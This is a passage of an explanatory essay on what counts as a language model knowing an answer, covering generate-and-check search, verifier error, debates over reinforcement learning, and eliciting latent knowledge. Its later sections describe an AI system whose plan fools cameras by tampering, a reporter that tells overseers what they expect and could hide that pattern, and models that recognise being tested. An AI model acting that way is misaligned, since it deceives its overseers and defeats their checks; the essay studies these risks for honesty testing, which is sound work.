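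The in-between view is also at some risk, because agreeing with a statement is a typical sign of believing it. A respondent who agrees with everything might therefore seem to be a little way toward believing everything. The pattern of answers removes this risk. The respondent agrees that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, but also agrees that Paris is, which is typical of someone who doesn't believe that Ouagadougou is. The respondent's other behavior doesn't favor either city, so there is no reason left to count the respondent as in between.

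Real models are rarely this extreme, but GPT 5.4 mini came close at medium effort, accepting more than half of the false statements in Davidson and colleagues' tests. A single "yes" from such a model is weak evidence that it recognizes anything, even though its verdicts as a whole contain some information.

A model can also reject some wrong answers but accept others. On the Volvo question, Gemma accepted "BMW Group" as readily as "Volvo Buses" but rejected "Stellantis". Its verdicts therefore depended on whether the company was plausible. To that extent it recognized something, but it couldn't tell Volvo from BMW as the maker of the bus.

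## Does an answer found only by generate-and-check search belong to the model?

Someone who reads out the index of an atlas will always find the right capital if a listener with an answer key says when to stop. A computer can solve any puzzle this way if there are finitely many possible answers and a reliable way to check them. So when a language model finds an answer only by producing many candidates and keeping one that passes a check, we may learn nothing from its success about what the model knows.

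### Blind guessing with a perfect checker

There are 288 correctly completed 4-by-4 sudoku grids. A program can solve any 4-by-4 puzzle by trying these grids in random order until one matches the given digits, which takes at most 288 tries. The same method works in principle on ordinary 9-by-9 puzzles, but there are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed 9-by-9 grids, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 200,000 years.

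The program has no idea how to solve either puzzle. It looks competent on the small one only because the list is short.

Tests of language models can have the same weakness. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, the model solved every one at least once. But a program that guessed randomly among those 30 values would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts. The model's perfect score is therefore no evidence that it can reason about probability.

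### Dividing the credit

We can measure in bits how much of the work a search does. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and choosing among M of them takes log₂ M bits. Choosing one of the 4-by-4 grids therefore takes 8.2 bits, and choosing one of the 9-by-9 grids takes 72.5.

Suppose a generator has probability p of producing the right answer in one attempt. The chance that at least one of N attempts is right can't exceed N × p, so choosing among N finished answers can make the right one at most N times as likely. Selection therefore adds at most log₂ N bits, however good the checker is, and doubling the number of attempts adds at most one bit.

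This gives a way to divide the credit:

log₂ M = log₂(pM) + log₂(1/p).

The first term on the right measures how much better the generator does than blind guessing, and the second measures the remainder, which search and checking must supply.

| Puzzle and generator | Chance of success per attempt | Bits from the generator | Bits left for search and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4, blind guessing | 1 in 288 | 0 | 8.2 |
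| 4-by-4, Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 9-by-9, blind guessing | 1 in 6.7 × 10^21 | 0 | 72.5 |
| 9-by-9, imaginary model | 1 in 1,000 | 62.5 | 10.0 |

The second row uses the average success rate from Song and colleagues' sudoku test and treats all the puzzles as equally hard. The imaginary model in the last row shows that a generator can supply most of the bits and still fail 999 times in 1,000.

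When an answer is long, almost all of the information in it has to come from the generator. Checking a trillion attempts at a complete proof would add at most 40 bits, about enough to specify eight random letters. Nobody could have found the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by generating whole proofs blindly and checking them.

The limit of log₂ N applies only to choosing among finished answers. If a checker could determine whether a partly filled grid can still be completed, a program could build the solution step by step, as the host did with the guest list, in at most 729 tries (nine digits for each of 81 cells). Most of the credit would then belong to the checker. Lean helps less than this because it can immediately reject an invalid step in a proof but can't determine whether a valid step leads toward a complete proof.

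The number of bits also doesn't show where the information came from. Selecting one candidate out of 288 takes 8.2 bits whether the checker computes that a grid is valid or retrieves from memory which city is the capital.

### Rare answers and fallible checkers

Most verifiers make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 108 accepted answers, about 8%, are right. Generating more answers wouldn't change this percentage.

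If a better generator got half its answers right, 90% of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right. With the weak generator, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers for even half of the accepted ones to be right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two collections of short programming tasks. Each task came with a basic set of tests and a longer set that caught more bugs. They used the basic tests as the verifier and the longer set to decide whether a program was correct. With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy is the share of programs passing the basic tests that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and in many cases it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many programs they sampled.

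They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when mistakes are penalized. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the basic tests lost points. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even with no points deducted for computing. At that penalty, using a program raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be correct. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where more of the programs that pass are wrong.

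Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so we can infer little from the exact numbers about newer models with better tests. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Using several verifiers can raise the ceiling. In the example where 1% of answers are right, three such verifiers that erred independently would all accept 729 right answers for every 99 wrong ones, so 88% of the answers that passed all three would be right. If they all made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8%.

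Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver on this principle. It combines the scores of 33 verifier models, giving more weight to the reliable ones. It estimates their reliability from the pattern of agreement among them and from correct labels for 1% of the questions. It assumes that the verifiers err independently of one another when judging right answers, and likewise when judging wrong ones. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B generate 100 answers to each question in four collections covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

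| How they chose the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain, while a simple average achieved almost none. Weaver did worse on a harder set of contest problems, where right answers were rare. Adding more verifiers brought diminishing returns because the verifiers tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

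One of the collections, GPQA Diamond, has science questions with four options each. Random guessing would almost certainly find the right option at least once in 100 attempts, but Llama did so on only 81% of the questions. Random guessing would therefore score higher than Llama on pass@100, even though Llama's first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. Weaver raised Llama's accuracy on these questions to 72%, but much of the improvement was due to the other models that judged its answers.

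Each additional sample also tends to help less than the one before. In a simple statistical model, Reddy M and Karmakar show that the expected quality of the selected answer grows roughly as ρ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's scores and true quality. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore increases expected quality by only about 41%. The formula is a rough guide, because some real language-model judges did much better than it predicted from their low correlation.

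### An efficient procedure

Suppose the imaginary model in the sudoku table, which is right once in 1,000 attempts, solves a 9-by-9 puzzle after a few thousand tries. The model may check its own grids reliably, or a separate program may check them. Whether the solution belongs to the model depends on what we count as having an answer.

In a 2011 essay on computational complexity for philosophers, Scott Aaronson asks why we say that we know the prime number 2^43,112,609 − 1, the largest on record at the time, but not the next prime after it. Each description picks out exactly one number. He answers that we have a provably efficient procedure for writing out the digits of the first number, but not for the second.

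Generate-and-check search can meet this standard. Encryption software finds 300-digit primes by picking random numbers and testing each one. About one number in 690 of that size is prime, so the search is short. The sudoku model also has an efficient procedure if it can check its own grids and its success rate doesn't collapse on larger ones. If a separate program does the checking, the model has only part of the procedure.

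The main difficulty is that "efficient" describes how the work grows with the size of a problem. For a single puzzle, a program that prints the solution is as efficient as possible, but we may have no way to find that program. The standard also seems to suit abilities better than knowledge, since someone with a fast factoring method may not yet know the factors of 8,633.

### An algorithm that answers yes

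Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a definition called algorithmic knowledge in 1994. An agent has some data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A, which takes a statement and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent knows the statement φ in this sense if

A(φ, ℓ) = "yes".

The definition avoids the problem of logical omniscience, because the algorithm may fail to reach a conclusion.

The statement is part of the input, so the agent doesn't have to produce it. If the sudoku model checks grids reliably, it algorithmically knows that a certain grid is the solution before it generates that grid, because it would output "yes" if given the grid. The search only finds which grid to check. If a separate program does the checking, the model has this knowledge only after it receives the program's verdict.

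Under this definition, an agent whose algorithm outputs "yes" for every statement would count as knowing everything, including falsehoods. Halpern, Moses and Vardi therefore pay special attention to sound algorithms, which output "yes" only when the agent's information guarantees that the statement is true. A proof checker can meet this condition, but a language model's verdicts usually don't. Even with a sound algorithm, the definition counts people as knowing a number's factors if they can check them by multiplying, so it better describes being able to confirm an answer than knowing it beforehand.

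### An efficient extractor

Cryptographers need a definition of knowledge because a user may want to prove to a website that they know a secret key without revealing it, and the proof is worthless if someone without the key could pass. Under Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich's 1992 definition, a machine that passes often enough counts as knowing the secret if an efficient program, called the extractor, can get the secret out of it. The extractor can restart the machine and query it repeatedly.

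Let p be the probability that the machine passes the test. The extractor must find the secret in an average time of at most

q(n) / (p − κ),

where n is the size of the problem and q is a fixed polynomial. The definition applies when p is greater than κ, the "knowledge error", which allows for passing without knowledge.

The simplest test for sudoku asks for a completed grid. A blind guesser passes once in 6.7 × 10^21 tries, and setting κ at that level gives it no credit. The imaginary model passes once in 1,000 tries, so an extractor that samples from it and checks each grid will need about 1,000 attempts on average. The model counts as knowing the solution whether or not it can check grids itself, because the extractor does the checking.

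However, the extractor may find the answer on its own. It can solve a 4-by-4 puzzle by trying all 288 grids without consulting the model. We should therefore ask how much harder it would be for the extractor to find the answer without the model.

This comparison separates memory from computation. For the invented disease in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, an extractor could go through a long list of drug names and keep the one the model accepts most confidently. It could not pick out that name without the model or its training data. But an extractor doesn't need the model's verdicts on finished sudoku grids, because a short program can provide the same ones.

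### Outside tools as part of the mind

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, just as another person, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto already believes the museum is at that address before he opens the notebook.

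Aizawa's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the four features Clark and Chalmers rely on. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and the information is there because he accepted it in the past.

A program that checks every grid the model produces could have the first two features, and the model could accept its verdicts automatically. The two would then arguably form a single system that could find the solution. But a newly found solution lacks the fourth feature, because nobody had accepted it before the search. The same is true if the model does its own checking. A file of solutions that the model had already found and checked would be much more like Otto's notebook.

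Aizawa objects to making trust a requirement. He imagines Dotto, who always remembers people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. Dotto seems to have normal memories even though he doesn't accept them. Chalmers replies in the comments that he and Clark never meant the four features as necessary conditions, only as what makes Otto a clear case. Another commenter suggests that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. That description fits language models well, which can produce an answer from memory and then reject it when asked to check.

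It seems accurate to say that the sudoku model can find the solution but doesn't know it until the search succeeds. Under the extractor definition alone, the model counts as knowing the solution whoever does the checking, because that definition ignores the work of finding the right grid. If a separate program does the checking, the ability to find the solution belongs to the model and the program together, although the model may still supply most of the information.

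### Did the base model already have the ability?

The same question arises about reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewards a model's correct attempts. Such training is generate-and-check search with the results built into the model. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given more, often tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

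In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range and that training made it more reliable but narrower. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, making it solve the problem every time takes 8 bits of information. A solution several pages long contains far more than that. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that most of the ability came from the base model, and it fits the sharpening account of self-training.

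But pass@256 assumes a perfect checker. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't do much with 256 solutions when only one is right, while a trained model that usually succeeds on its first attempt is useful without a checker. The base model and the answer key together had the ability, and training transferred part of what the answer key contributed into the model.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

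A base model may also get the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, but say this would take an astronomical number of attempts. That is true of whole solutions, but random guessing can find a short final answer in far fewer attempts. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right within 1,024 attempts.

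Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

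Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with a larger comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. On easier problems the advantage was less clear, and on Minerva there was none.

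The judge's mistakes could push this result in either direction. If the judge accepted flawed reasoning, the base model would benefit more, since it more often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. If the judge rejected sound but untidy reasoning, the base model would look worse than it was. The researchers had the judge assess each solution several times and checked some verdicts by hand, which reduces both risks but doesn't remove them.

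Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to the right answer, solutions with sound reasoning earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common. The checker doesn't need to read the reasoning, but the model must already produce some sound reasoning.

### How reliable does an ability have to be?

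Dragoi and colleagues avoid counting lucky answers by requiring a minimum success rate. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, while another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first solves 99.9% of the problems at least once and the second still solves 50%. But with τ set to 80%, the first model's Cover@τ is zero and the second's is 50%.

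If G(τ) is the Cover@τ score, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of the scores at every threshold. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the measure mostly counts problems the model solves very rarely.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on five kinds of math problems that differed from those used in training. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, and KL-Cov is a variant meant to keep the model's answers varied.

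| Model | Average accuracy | Problems right at least 20% of the time | Problems right at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models could reliably solve many problems that the original model solved only rarely or sometimes. Training gave them new abilities if having an ability means being able to use it when needed, but perhaps not if one success in hundreds of attempts is enough. No threshold is obviously right, but we can at least require a model to do clearly better than guessing with the same number of attempts.

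### Problems the base model never solved

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems as they trained a seven-billion-parameter model. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

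The researchers blame training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

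Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, however. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable from the start. Allowing unlimited attempts wouldn't settle the question either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as every problem it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a model that gives every token a nonzero probability would eventually produce any finite answer, so its boundary would include every problem with a finite answer.

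*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a stronger case for new abilities. It studied programming tasks where a four-billion-parameter model had a measured pass@k of zero. Rewarding only fully correct programs was useless at first because the model produced none. The researchers therefore first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs succeeded. Then the model suddenly found the right strategy, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points. Saying that the base model already had this ability would stretch the meaning of "ability" too far, since repeated sampling with a pass/fail checker had found no correct programs.

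At the other extreme, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong at temperature 0 before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, which is unsurprising because it was right in 23.5% of single attempts on average. Here it is fair to say that the base model had the ability but used it unreliably. The same study found that much longer training could also modestly improve reasoning.

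Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it can do each step but never combines them, it has to learn the combination, and if it lacks some steps, it has to learn those first. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning failed when the models could do every step but never produced a complete solution during training. It worked well after they had seen a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps.

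Studies of models' internals don't settle the question either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes what models write without changing how they represent arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable connection to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. These findings can both be right because the two studies examined different features.

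Whether training can develop a rare success also depends on how long the model keeps producing it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on a game in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key has failed twice, a hammer is the better choice, and the researchers controlled how rare this choice was in the training games. When it appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, the models did not learn it in any of 90 reinforcement learning runs, and they used the hammer even less than before those runs.

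The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups of attempts in which the hammer was likely to work at least once. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. The researchers then trained the models that had seen the hammer in 1 of 232 decisions for four or eight times longer, and the models learned to use it in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly as predicted. Because the base models were unchanged, the earlier failures were due to too little training, not a limit on what the models could learn.

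## What the distinction changes when we ask a model to report what it knows

Researchers who test a model's knowledge usually have the right answers already, but people who consult a model usually don't, so they have to rely on what it tells them.

### A guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under a possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best.

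The diamond may look safe in a video because the plan stops a thief, or because someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People would rate both videos equally highly. But to predict the second video, the predictor had to take the tampering into account. It therefore has information that people need, and "eliciting latent knowledge" means getting the predictor to report it.

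Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled them too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

Alignment researchers call information like this inaccessible. People can compare the predicted video with the actual video, but in the cases that matter they can't check where the diamond is. Training a model to predict videos also doesn't automatically teach it to describe the underlying situation. Similarly, a model that forecasts a patient's test results might track a disease it has never learned to report.

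### What "knows" means here

The Alignment Research Center describes its goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. In its full problem statement, the Center says a model shouldn't give an answer A if it unambiguously "knows" that A is worse than some other answer, A′.

Christiano and colleagues don't define "knows", and for now they leave the decision to human judgment. They do list signs that together make a strong case:

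- the question is about something real, with effects that people roughly understand;
- A and A′ are very different answers;
- the model understands the question, and would answer correctly where people could check;
- some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and the model makes better predictions because of it.

The last sign distinguishes the diamond's location from the factors of 8,633. The predictor worked out where the diamond was before anyone asked, because predicting the video required it. Someone who confirms that 89 × 97 is 8,633 had not already used the fact that these are the factors.

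It is harder to say whether a model knows a fact that it has stored but can't recall. Suppose a model partway through learning the invented facts names the wrong drug for Blue Striped Axzazari, but when shown suggested answers, it would accept the correct drug, Hoibalbali, and reject the one it named. If its verdicts on suggested answers count as knowledge, it has given an answer that it knows is worse, but if only information that shapes its current output counts, it has made an honest mistake. The problem statement is compatible with both readings. Christiano and colleagues don't have to choose between them, because they look for failures in which nobody would dispute that the model knew, but anyone who tests real models for honesty does.

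### Why practice on easy questions may not be enough

The obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions about them. People can train it on questions simple enough that they are sure of the answers, then hope it also answers harder questions truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think only of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds where the diamond is and picks the matching description. The human simulator instead answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

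Both reporters are right whenever people can tell what happened, so they do equally well in training. They give different answers when the camera footage is misleading. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistakes. A model can therefore accept every right answer and reject every wrong one on questions that people can check, and still mislead them on the rest.

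Comparing answers across many plans might expose the human simulator. Suppose that for plans with a certain feature, the predictor expects tampering 49% of the time and a successful defense of the diamond 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the videos. People don't understand the feature and consider both explanations equally likely, at 1% each. The two reporters would give these answers:

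| Claim | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |

The human simulator almost never makes both claims about the same plan, since a person who has one explanation for the video doesn't need the other. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. An evaluator could look for this pattern without knowing where the diamond was in any single case. But Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern. They also found possible failures in every training method they had examined closely.

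### Questions that supply the answer and questions that don't

"Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is a closed question, so the model only has to choose between yes and no. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy. A direct translator will answer no, even if the person asking has never thought of glass copies, because the question covers every way of removing the diamond.

To answer an open question like "What is wrong with this plan?", the model has to pick out the swap from everything else it has worked out about the plan and put it into words. It might mention a worn door hinge instead. The person could then ask about particular suspicions, such as whether someone had blocked the camera or cut the power, and get a truthful "no" each time without asking about a glass copy.

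"Is anything wrong?" falls in between because it takes a yes-or-no answer but doesn't name a fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* trained OpenAI models on all three kinds of question, mostly about summaries. The models learned to say whether a summary had a flaw, to name one, and to judge a flaw that had already been named. In one example, a story about a king ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", and a model summarizes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The flaw to judge was that the summary didn't mention that the setting is a video game.

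The same models learned all of these tasks, so a gap between tasks can't be explained by one model having information that another lacked. In larger models, the ability to name flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with the ability to detect them. The researchers took this to mean that the models may still have relevant knowledge that they don't express. That is plausible, but a model might also call a summary flawed based on a general impression of its length or style, with no particular flaw to report. Asking the model to pick the real flaw from a list that includes several convincing false ones would help distinguish these explanations.

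People can also let another system make the suggestions. In the same study, people found about 50% more flaws when they could see critiques written by a model, even though the models often had trouble naming flaws. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest training an AI critic to point out ways a person's judgment of a video might be wrong. Someone could then ask the predictor a closed question about each possible error the critic raises.

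A long list of suspicions will produce false alarms, though. Suppose the critic raises 20 suspicions, one of which is right, and the model judges them as accurately as GPT 5.4 judged answers about basketball scores from around 2013 (it accepted 80% of right answers and rejected 88% of wrong ones). On average, the model would confirm 0.8 right suspicions and 2.3 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the confirmed suspicions would be right. Its verdicts would help in deciding what to inspect first, but they wouldn't be reliable enough to establish what happened.

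Christiano and colleagues accept that some events will go unreported because people have no way to ask about them. In their example, Bob says "7" when asked for a random number. They would still accept "chance" as an explanation if tiny machines in his brain had influenced the choice. But if the machines had replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and made him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be wrong to say that he gave this answer because he had learned it in school. People have a definite explanation in mind for the second answer, and it is false.

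Christiano and colleagues think answers to such limited questions may be enough, because people can at least ask whether they are safe and leave harder questions until they understand more. This argument is most convincing where people already know what they want to protect, as with the diamond, and less convincing for subtle manipulation. For example, an advertisement could be designed to change someone's values years later without causing anything they would recognize as harm. Christiano and colleagues don't expect their questions to reveal this kind of manipulation and propose dealing with it separately.

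### What should a model say when it would recognize the answer?

Suppose someone asks which drug cures Blue Striped Axzazari, and the model can't name Hoibalbali but would confirm it if someone suggested it. The model could answer "I don't know", list some possibilities or offer to search.

GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most open questions about facts with little coverage. Davidson and colleagues consider this desirable because it almost never got them right. But the model didn't refuse as readily when asked to verify answers, so we can't infer much from its refusals about how reliable its "yes" or "no" would be.

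A person who is told only "I don't know" may give up when a single suggestion would have settled the matter. "I can't name it, but I'd probably recognize it" is more informative if it is true. A model can say this honestly only if it can predict whether it would recognize the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on the related task of predicting whether they could answer a question before seeing any proposed answer. The models did fairly well, but their estimates were less reliable on new kinds of questions. Researchers could test predictions of recognition similarly, by recording the model's prediction and then offering it right and wrong answers.

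A model could truthfully say much the same about the factors of 8,633, but it would be describing its ability to multiply. Saying "I could check a suggestion by multiplying" would make this clear without implying that the model has the factors stored somewhere.

A list of possible answers gives the person something to check, but it helps only if the right answer is on the list. The confidence figures can also mislead. On the Volvo question, Gemma's samples strongly favored BMW, but when it judged each answer separately, it accepted "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, which supports little more than even odds between the two companies. The percentages on the list should add up to 100%, with some reserved for "none of these".

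Offering to search makes sense because thinking often recovers facts a model can't recall at once. Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to think also became more consistent when they did, which suggests they weren't just making more varied guesses. But thinking takes time and money, and a model has to recognize when its first attempt isn't good enough. Calderon and colleagues call this a problem of metacognition, or knowledge of one's own knowledge.

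The best default seems to be for the model to say "I can't recall it, but I can look further or check a suggestion" when it has evidence that it can do what it offers reliably. A list of possible answers is more useful when the person can easily check them, as a mechanic can with five possible causes of a fault. Someone who is given five possible names for a thief and can't check them may accuse four innocent people.

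A model that says "I don't know" and later confirms the right answer hasn't necessarily lied. It may have failed to recall the answer, or it may have worked out that the answer was right only after someone suggested it. The evidence of a lie would be stronger if the model could readily produce the answer when it had no reason to hide it, or if it had already used the answer in its plans. For example, if a vault system has steered its cameras away from the glass copy, it's implausible that it failed to recall the copy when asked.

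### Choosing a standard

The table compares six standards that a model might have to meet before we say that it knows an answer.

| The model must … | What it may wrongly credit | What it may miss | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer at once | Lucky guesses and quick calculations | Facts that come back only with thinking | Deciding whether to rely on a quick reply |
| answer after a fixed amount of reasoning | Answers the model worked out only when asked | Facts it can recognize but not recall | Honesty tests with open questions |
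| produce the answer within N samples | Guesses, when there are few possible answers | Stored facts it almost never produces | Dangerous abilities, when a user can check the results |
| rank the answer above hard alternatives | A good sense of what is plausible | Facts for which a wrong answer is more familiar | Claims about stored facts |
| accept the right answer and reject wrong ones | Answers checked by fresh computation | Answers it ranks first but still rejects | Honesty tests with closed questions |
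| yield the answer to an efficient extractor | Answers the extractor could have found by itself | Information that takes too long to extract | Dangerous abilities, when a skilled user can query the model repeatedly |

An honesty test should use the same kind of question to establish what a model can report and to check whether it reports it. For a closed question, researchers can first measure the model's verdicts when it has no reason to mislead anyone, then ask again when the truth is unwelcome. For an open question, they should first confirm that the model can produce the answer after a similar amount of reasoning. If they confirmed only that it could recognize the answer, they would mistake failures of recall for lies. They also need to offer wrong answers, including outdated ones, since a model may accept an outdated answer as well as the current one.

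These comparisons assume that the model behaves naturally in the first setting. Davidson and colleagues found signs that recent models recognize when someone is testing them, which makes that assumption less safe. The comparisons also need questions with known answers, so they can't rule out a human simulator.

Tests of dangerous abilities should be more lenient about what counts as success, because the main risk is underestimating the model. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a computer system once in 500 attempts. An evaluator who tries 20 times has a 96% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who can make 2,000 attempts and test each one on a copy of the system has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. The right number of samples therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make and check.

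Recognition can be dangerous too. A model that can't devise an attack might still tell someone which of their ten ideas would work, and asking it an open-ended question wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators should therefore also test how well the model judges suggested answers, and compare the results with what the person could achieve without the model. If the person could easily test all ten ideas, the model's verdicts add little danger.

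The most useful tests of whether a model has stored a fact present the right answer among wrong answers that are hard to rule out, and prevent the model from reasoning at length. Researchers should also give the same test to a similar model that was not trained on the fact, since a model may be able to pick the right answer on plausibility alone.
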